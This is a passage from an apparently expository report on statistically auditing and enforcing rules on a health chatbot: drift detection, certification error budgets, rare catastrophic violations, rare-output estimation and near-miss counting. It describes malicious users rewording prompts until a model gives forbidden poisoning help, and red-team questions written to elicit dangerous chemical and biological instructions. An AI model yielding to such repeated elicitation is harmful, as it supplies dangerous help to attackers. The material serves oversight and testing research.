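A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), uses ordinary prompts with one answer each and calculates how likely the claimed model is to give those answers. A regulator with access to the audited model might be able to run such a test on the conversations it has already sampled.

### Watching the violation rate between audits

The most direct way to detect drift is to keep measuring the violation rate. Suppose the rate jumps from 0.8% to 2% in the middle of a 30-day month. The monthly average is then 1.4%, and a sample of 1,200 conversations from that month has about a one in three chance of containing the 19 violations needed for a finding. If it contains fewer, the regulator's next chance comes at the end of the following month, 45 days after the jump.

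The regulator could spread the same work over the month by reading 40 conversations a day. But it can't run an ordinary test every day, because the chances of a false alarm accumulate, as they do when an audit is checked after every batch. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable system. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated an ordinary test after every new observation and got false alarms in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

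Factories have long used control charts to detect changes. An inspector plots each day's count of defects and investigates if it is more than three standard deviations above the average. If the regulator checks 40 conversations a day and the violation rate is 0.8%, it expects 0.32 violations a day, with a standard deviation of 0.56, so it would investigate any day with three or more. This method works well for sudden large failures but is slow to detect a moderate rise, because the regulator judges each day separately and would not investigate a run of days with one or two violations each.

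A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive days. For the chatbot, the regulator could update a score each day:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + violations found today − 0.5)

The 0.5 lies between the 0.32 violations a day expected at a rate of 0.8% and the 0.8 expected at 2%. The score therefore tends to fall at the lower rate and rise at the higher one. It never drops below zero, so a long clean record can't hide a new problem. The table shows how the alarm level affects false alarms and delay, if the score is zero when the rate jumps:

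| Alarm rule | Average days to a false alarm at 0.8% | Average days to an alarm at exactly 1% | Average days to detect a jump to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, three violations in a day | 250 | 130 | 22 |
| Cumulative sum, score of 4 | 280 | 100 | 13 |
| Cumulative sum, score of 5 | 680 | 180 | 16 |
| Cumulative sum, score of 6 | 1,640 | 310 | 19 |

With an alarm level of 5, the test would detect the mid-month jump before the end of the month about 60% of the time, compared with one in three for the monthly sample. This is partly because weaker evidence is enough to set off the alarm. A provider at exactly 1% would set it off about twice a year, so an alarm should lead to a fresh sample and not directly to a fine.

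Daily reading also has to be compatible with a sealed audit. The provider could send the regulator a copy of every conversation, or a large random batch, and would then not know which 40 the reviewers read.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, updated after every observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The regulator can therefore check the intervals as often as it likes.

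One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the violation rate is at most 1%. Each conversation with a violation doubles the gambler's money, and each one without multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99), or 1, so the gambler has no advantage. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20. If the gambler reaches $20, the regulator can reject the claim. Repeating the bet against every possible rate, and keeping the rates that are not rejected, produces the confidence sequence.

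If the rate were 2% from the start, the gambler would need about three weeks to detect it at 40 conversations a day. After six months at 0.8%, though, almost all the money would be gone, and a jump to 2% would take more than seven months to detect. The regulator could instead divide the $1 into 12 bets and start one each month. A jump at the start of a month would then take about five weeks to detect, compared with 16 days for the cumulative-sum test. But a provider at or below 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year.

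deVadoss simulated a betting monitor on runs of 2,000 cases, with the failure rate rising halfway through. When it rose from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every run, after 55 cases on average. When it rose only to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in just 45% of runs, after an average of 490 cases. It had 1,000 cases in which to detect the rise, so a longer run would probably have caught more. Still, a monitor that reliably detects a collapse may overlook a fourfold increase for a long time.

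After an alarm, the simulated system switched to a fallback that failed in 1% of cases. This reduced failures from about 220 to 41 per run after the large rise, and from 100 to 84 after the small one. The fallback may also cost more, as a pharmacist would. Switching is worthwhile only if the extra cost per case is less than 0.19 times the loss from one failure after the large rise, or 0.07 times after the small one. A regulator that counted only failures would ignore this cost and always favour switching.

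A change in the grader can also look like drift. Li's remedy is to have the current grader regularly re-judge a fixed set of items that have human verdicts. The chatbot can't affect those items, so a shift in their scores means that the grader has changed. When Li replaced one version of a model grader with another, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter grading instructions, it did so in 110 of 120. The grader has to re-judge the fixed items often enough that the alarm about the grader sounds before, or soon after, the alarm about the chatbot.

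### Error budgets for repeated certification

A provider whose certificate lapses several times a year will need many audits, and each audit gives a noncompliant system another chance to pass by luck. An error budget sets how much of this risk the regulator accepts across all the audits.

deVadoss compared three budgets in simulated series of 24 audits, each with 400 items and a tolerance of 5%. On average, 70% of the systems were acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%. The rest were exactly at 5% and should not have passed.

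| Budget | Allowed chance of a false certificate | Acceptable systems certified | Series with at least one false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 2.5% in the first audit, then half the previous level each time | 21% | 1% |
| Fixed reset | 5% in every audit | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | Varies with earlier results | 92% | 34% |

Halving the allowed error with each audit keeps the chance of any false certificate below 5%, however many audits there are, but it soon makes certification almost impossible. If the health chatbot needed a new certificate every month, the allowed error in the twelfth audit would be about 0.001%. To pass, the provider would need a sample of 1,200 conversations with no violations. If the true violation rate were 0.5%, half the tolerance, the chatbot would have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing, compared with 61% under a fixed 5% level.

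A fixed reset avoids this but doesn't limit the risk over the whole series. Alpha-investing gives the provider a small allowance for error. Each audit uses up some of it, and each certificate issued restores some. This keeps the expected share of certificates that are false to roughly 5%, though it doesn't limit the chance of ever issuing a false one.

In this simulation, alpha-investing did slightly worse than the fixed reset on both measures in the table, and 2.7% of its certificates were false by deVadoss's measure, compared with 1.6% for the fixed reset. Its advantage is that its guarantee holds even if most systems are unacceptable. If a provider kept submitting systems exactly at the tolerance, a fixed reset would still certify a few of them, and every certificate would be false. Under alpha-investing, the remaining permitted error would shrink and certificates would become rarer.

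A provider could escape any of these budgets by splitting one service into several, each with a fresh budget. deVadoss would therefore set a single budget for the whole company and let the company divide it among its services. This requires the regulator to know which services belong to the same company.

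## Rare and catastrophic violations

The health chatbot breaks its dose rule often enough for violations to turn up in any large sample. Suppose a second rule forbids it from helping anyone poison another person, and it breaks that rule in one conversation in a million. That is ten conversations a month, each of which could lead to a death, and an audit of 1,200 conversations will almost certainly miss all of them.

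### The rule of three

A sample without violations doesn't prove that there were none. If the true violation rate is p, each randomly chosen conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

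For 1,200 clean conversations, the bound is 3/1,200, or 0.25%, so the month could still contain 25,000 violations. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, the regulator would need about 3 million clean conversations. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 500,000 hours, a month's work for about 3,000 reviewers.

| True violation rate | Violations a month | Chance that a sample of 1,200 contains at least one |
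|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 70% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.12% |

At the lowest rate, a regulator that drew a new sample every month would wait about 70 years, on average, to find a violation.

A sample of 1,200 conversations can still reveal a provider that far exceeds the permitted rate of violations. If the rule permits one violation in a million conversations, a single confirmed violation in the sample is strong evidence of a breach, because a compliant chatbot would produce one in at most 0.12% of such samples. The audit would catch a provider at a thousand times the permitted rate about 70% of the time, but it could never certify that a provider complied.

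### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

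Engineers had hoped to shorten such tests with reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how fast it fell as programmers fixed earlier bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

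Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs in service but can process test inputs quickly. With one real input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A chatbot partly fits this exception because a provider can run thousands of copies and get 3 million test answers quickly. But someone has to judge the answers, and the test questions have to resemble what users ask.

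The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Aviation therefore relies heavily on controlling how companies develop software. Its standard, DO-178, requires a fully traceable development process, according to Levy and Perl, who report that no commercial crash on record resulted from a failure of software certified under it. That record leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, in which the software did what a dangerous specification required.

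Another approach is to prove mathematically that software cannot break a rule. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that this is feasible only if engineers design the system with such proofs in mind. Nobody designs chatbots that way. Levy and Perl also note that exact proofs become impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. Cars that did have fatal crashes would need to drive much further:

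| What the test has to show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20% below human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 500 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before they released the cars.

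The robotaxi company Waymo has since collected much of this evidence by carrying passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes how published comparisons with human drivers grew from 7.1 million driverless miles in a 2024 study to 56.7 million in 2025. Waymo (2026) reported 270 million by September 2026. Human drivers at the rate above would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that the cars were no worse than people. With one death, the upper bound on their death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

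The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's safety data for 220.6 million miles, through March 2026, imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a 94% reduction, with a statistical uncertainty range of roughly 82% to 99%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, separately found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

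Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for three areas. The rule of three explains why these results differ so much in value:

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of none if Waymo were no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 1.2 | 29% |

Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. It still is for deaths, but not for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

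Waymo's total also combines the records of different software versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) divides crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 among three versions, over about 116 million miles. If each version drove a third of that distance, human drivers would have had about 0.4 deaths over one version's share. By the time a fleet has driven far enough to measure its death rate, the company may have replaced the software that drove most of the miles.

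### When an average is the wrong measure

Even a perfectly measured violation rate can be a poor guide to harm if a few events cause most of it. Suppose the chatbot's 100,000 dose violations a month cause an average of $50 in harm each, or $5 million in total. Suppose one conversation in a billion leads to a disaster that causes $1 billion in harm. The chatbot has a billion conversations every 100 months, so disasters cause an average of $10 million in harm a month, twice as much as the dose violations.

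A regulator that read every conversation would find no disaster in 99 months out of 100. A larger sample would not help, because the worst disaster usually hasn't happened yet.

A violation rate is an average over the questions people happen to ask, but a malicious user can choose questions that are more likely to produce a violation. If one wording gets forbidden help once in 1,000 tries, someone who uses software to send it 3,000 times in an afternoon has a 95% chance of getting that help at least once.

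If the poisoner then finds a more reliable wording and posts it online, ten violations a month could become thousands in a day. The previous month's sample might have yielded a correct estimate of the old rate but no sign of the coming increase. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives this as a main reason to study inputs that seem too rare to matter. Levy and Perl's proposed test deliberately excludes attacks and covers only failures that arise from the system itself.

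### Searching the risky traffic

The regulator can find more of these violations by reading suspicious conversations at a higher rate, as in the stratified audit of the dose rule. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of the chatbot's conversations as possible requests for help with poisoning. Reading all 10,000 flagged conversations would take about 1,700 hours a month, enough work for ten or eleven full-time reviewers. If the filter catches nine of every ten real cases, reviewers would find about nine violations a month instead of one every 70 years.

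They would still not know how many violations the filter missed. If they also read 1,200 of the unflagged conversations and found none, the upper bound for all the unflagged conversations would be about 25,000, as before.

The regulator could test the filter on known examples instead. If the filter catches all 30 of 30 examples, then by the rule of three it misses at most about 10% of similar cases. But a request disguised as research for a crime novel, or written in a language the filter handles badly, may not resemble any of the 30. Searching risky traffic is therefore a good way to find and stop violations, but it gives only weak evidence that few remain.

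### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate the probability of outputs that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. One of them, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common in a test and then corrects for this. Suppose one real conversation in 100,000 concerns a certain toxic plant, and an auditor asks about that plant in one test in ten. The plant is 10,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each dangerous answer about it counts as 1/10,000 of a violation. Five such answers in 1,000 tests would give an estimated rate of 5 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in 2 million. For a system that handles 10 million conversations a month, that is five violations a month.

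In general, the auditor weights each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of input x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test. This gives an unbiased estimate if the auditor knows both probabilities and the test can reach every input that triggers the behaviour.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer. The researcher records activations for ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the rare output. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 65,536 real sets yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

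Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The rare event was a model choosing a particular token next. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

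*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero because it found no input that produced them. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the probability because the two parts of the activations were not really independent.

Parulekar and Liu developed a method that approaches the rare event through a series of more common steps. Six steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a combined probability of one in a million, and each step is common enough to sample. The method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's activation method on the one- and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model. But when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because its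 errors were mostly overestimates.

A regulator might accept overestimates when deciding where to investigate, but not when setting a fine. These methods are also far from usable on a chatbot. The experiments cover only single tokens, whereas a poisoner would need an answer many tokens long. The researchers also set the probability of every input themselves, but nobody knows the probability of every question a user might ask. Activation extrapolation also requires access to the model's internals.

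### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with whole questions and much larger models. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the forbidden behaviour. A test with one answer per question may find no violations, but measuring these probabilities shows how likely each question was to produce one.

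The elicitation probability of the riskiest question is likely to rise as people ask more questions, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises predictably. They give each question a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of questions, then extend the line to larger numbers of questions. If the pattern holds, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln p for the riskiest question by the same fraction.

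In the following invented example, −ln p falls by a third each time:

| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the riskiest question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

An auditor who sent each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no violation. But according to the forecast, a million questions would probably include one that produces the forbidden answer about once in 15 tries.

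To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write questions meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

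Because the forecast depends on ten questions, an unlucky selection can distort it. The experiments extended forecasts to at most 1,000 times as many questions and assumed that the kind of question stayed the same, which would not hold if an attacker changed tactics. Detecting a probability of one in 10,000 by asking the same question repeatedly also takes tens of thousands of answers. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most tests by reading the model's probabilities for a particular harmful text, which an outside auditor may be unable to do.

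One proposal is to use the method to monitor a deployed system. A regulator could take questions about poisoning that the chatbot had refused and have the provider run each one 1,000 more times on the same configuration. If the chatbot gave forbidden help in five of the runs for a question, the provider could fix the problem before a user got the same answer.

### Counting near misses

Such a question is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they are easier to measure with a sample. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) applied the same idea to self-driving cars. He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags would still keep many crashes from being fatal. About a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016)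 replied that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

Waymo's record allows a rough test of Bishop's idea. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about one serious-injury crash for every 17 crashes with any injury. At that ratio, the roughly 156 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars would have included about nine serious ones, but there were only about three. Counting all injury crashes would have correctly shown an improvement over human drivers, but using that count to estimate serious crashes would have given about three times the actual number.

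The ratio probably changed because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Another system could have few minor crashes but a new kind of severe one. A count of minor collisions would not have predicted the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet.

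For the chatbot, a near miss might occur when the model writes instructions for poisoning someone and a separate filter blocks them. If the model writes such instructions in one conversation in 1,000 and the filter misses one in 1,000 of them, the combined rate seems to be one in a million. The regulator could measure each rate with a few thousand samples.

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the filter works as well on the model's real failures as on the test items. If unusual wording confuses both the model and the filter, the filter might miss one real failure in ten. The combined rate would be one in 10,000, or 1,000 violations a month instead of ten. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several separately written programs as backups for each other. Engineers can't assume that the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment can establish independence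 at such low failure rates.

If a regulator fined providers for near misses, providers would have a reason to stop recording them. American aviation avoids this problem in two ways. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their unintentional violations.

### Enforcement where sampling cannot reach

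Incident reports can alert a regulator to a single event that a sample would miss. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But the company's report to federal regulators had omitted the dragging, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report. Reporting rules therefore need penalties for omissions and a way to check reports against logs.

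Reports also give a count without a rate. American robotaxi companies must report crashes, but *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* had to estimate miles from Waymo's published milestones, allowing for a total between 100 and 130 million. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said the federal data system was not good enough for continuously monitoring a large-scale expansion. An AI law could avoid this gap by requiring providers to report the number of conversations along with any incidents.

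Whistleblowers can reveal dangers that leave no trace in users' conversations, such as a test result that managers ignored or a safeguard that engineers switched off to save money. They may also be the only people who know that an incident report is false. Whistleblowing depends on someone inside the company recognizing the danger and having enough legal protection to report it.

Testers can look for the worst case before a system is released and hurts anyone. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss dangerous behaviour if testers look in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't set an upper bound on the risk. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain after testing, and recommended pilot projects and rules designed to change as evidence arrived.

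The rule of three can help set the pace of a pilot deployment. After n conversations without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is about 3/n. At that rate, the next n conversations would contain about three disasters on average, and the next 10n would contain about 30. A regulator could therefore limit each stage to the number of conversations already completed safely. This works only if someone would notice the harm and users keep asking similar questions.

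Legislators can also require safeguards and have the regulator use sampling to check whether they operate. Suppose the law requires a second filter to check every answer in a conversation about poisons, and 10,000 conversations a month qualify. Poisonings are too rare to measure by sampling, but the regulator could sample 1,200 of these conversations to estimate how often the provider skipped the check. It could also send the filter 3,000 dangerous answers disguised as ordinary traffic. If the filter blocked all of them, the regulator could infer that it misses at most about 0.1% of similar answers.

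This makes the best use of sampling, but a provider could operate a safeguard exactly as required even if it doesn't work. The Boeing crashes show the danger of checking only whether software follows its specification. The regulator should therefore keep testing the safeguard against new attacks and change the requirement when the safeguard fails.

Liability gives providers a reason to prevent disasters even when no audit has detected the risk. But a company worth $50 million can lose only $50 million, even if it causes $1 billion in harm. Compulsory insurance can cover more of the loss, and an insurer can demand safeguards before it agrees to insure a provider.

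To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. If a $1 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the premium has to cover $10 million a year in expected losses. If the chance is 0.1%, it has to cover $1 million. Five years without a disaster would be likely in either case, so they would barely help the insurer tell which estimate is right.

When a company's record is short, actuaries often use credibility weighting, which combines it with the record of a wider group and gives the company's own record more weight as it grows. This is useful for ordinary robotaxi crashes, which are common enough to count. For a disaster that no chatbot has yet caused, the wider group has no useful record either. Kalra and Paddock suggested that developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability during pilots. That would make large losses easier to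 bear, but it would reduce the developer's incentive to prevent them.

### Whether sampling draws effort towards minor violations

A provider with a fixed safety budget can reduce its expected fines by correcting dose advice, but spending money on preventing poisonings barely changes what a random sample measures. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks can draw effort away from the rest. A regulator has the same incentive if legislators judge it by the number of breaches it finds.

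The concern is justified, but frequent violations still deserve attention. In the earlier example, they cause $5 million in harm every month, while the disaster may not happen for years. Sampling also requires complete logs, tested graders and legal access to conversations, all of which investigators would need after a disaster. Sometimes the same improvements reduce both kinds of harm, as Waymo's did for minor and serious crashes. That is less likely for the chatbot, because improving its dose advice would not stop a poisoner.

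The regulator can reduce the distortion by keeping the fine for dose violations close to the gain it is meant to remove and setting a separate, larger fine for skipping the safeguards against poisoning. It could also reserve a fixed share of its reviewers' time for high-risk conversations, whatever the dose audit finds. When a sample contains no poisonings, the regulator should publish the upper bound as well, so that the provider cannot advertise the result as proof that none occurred.
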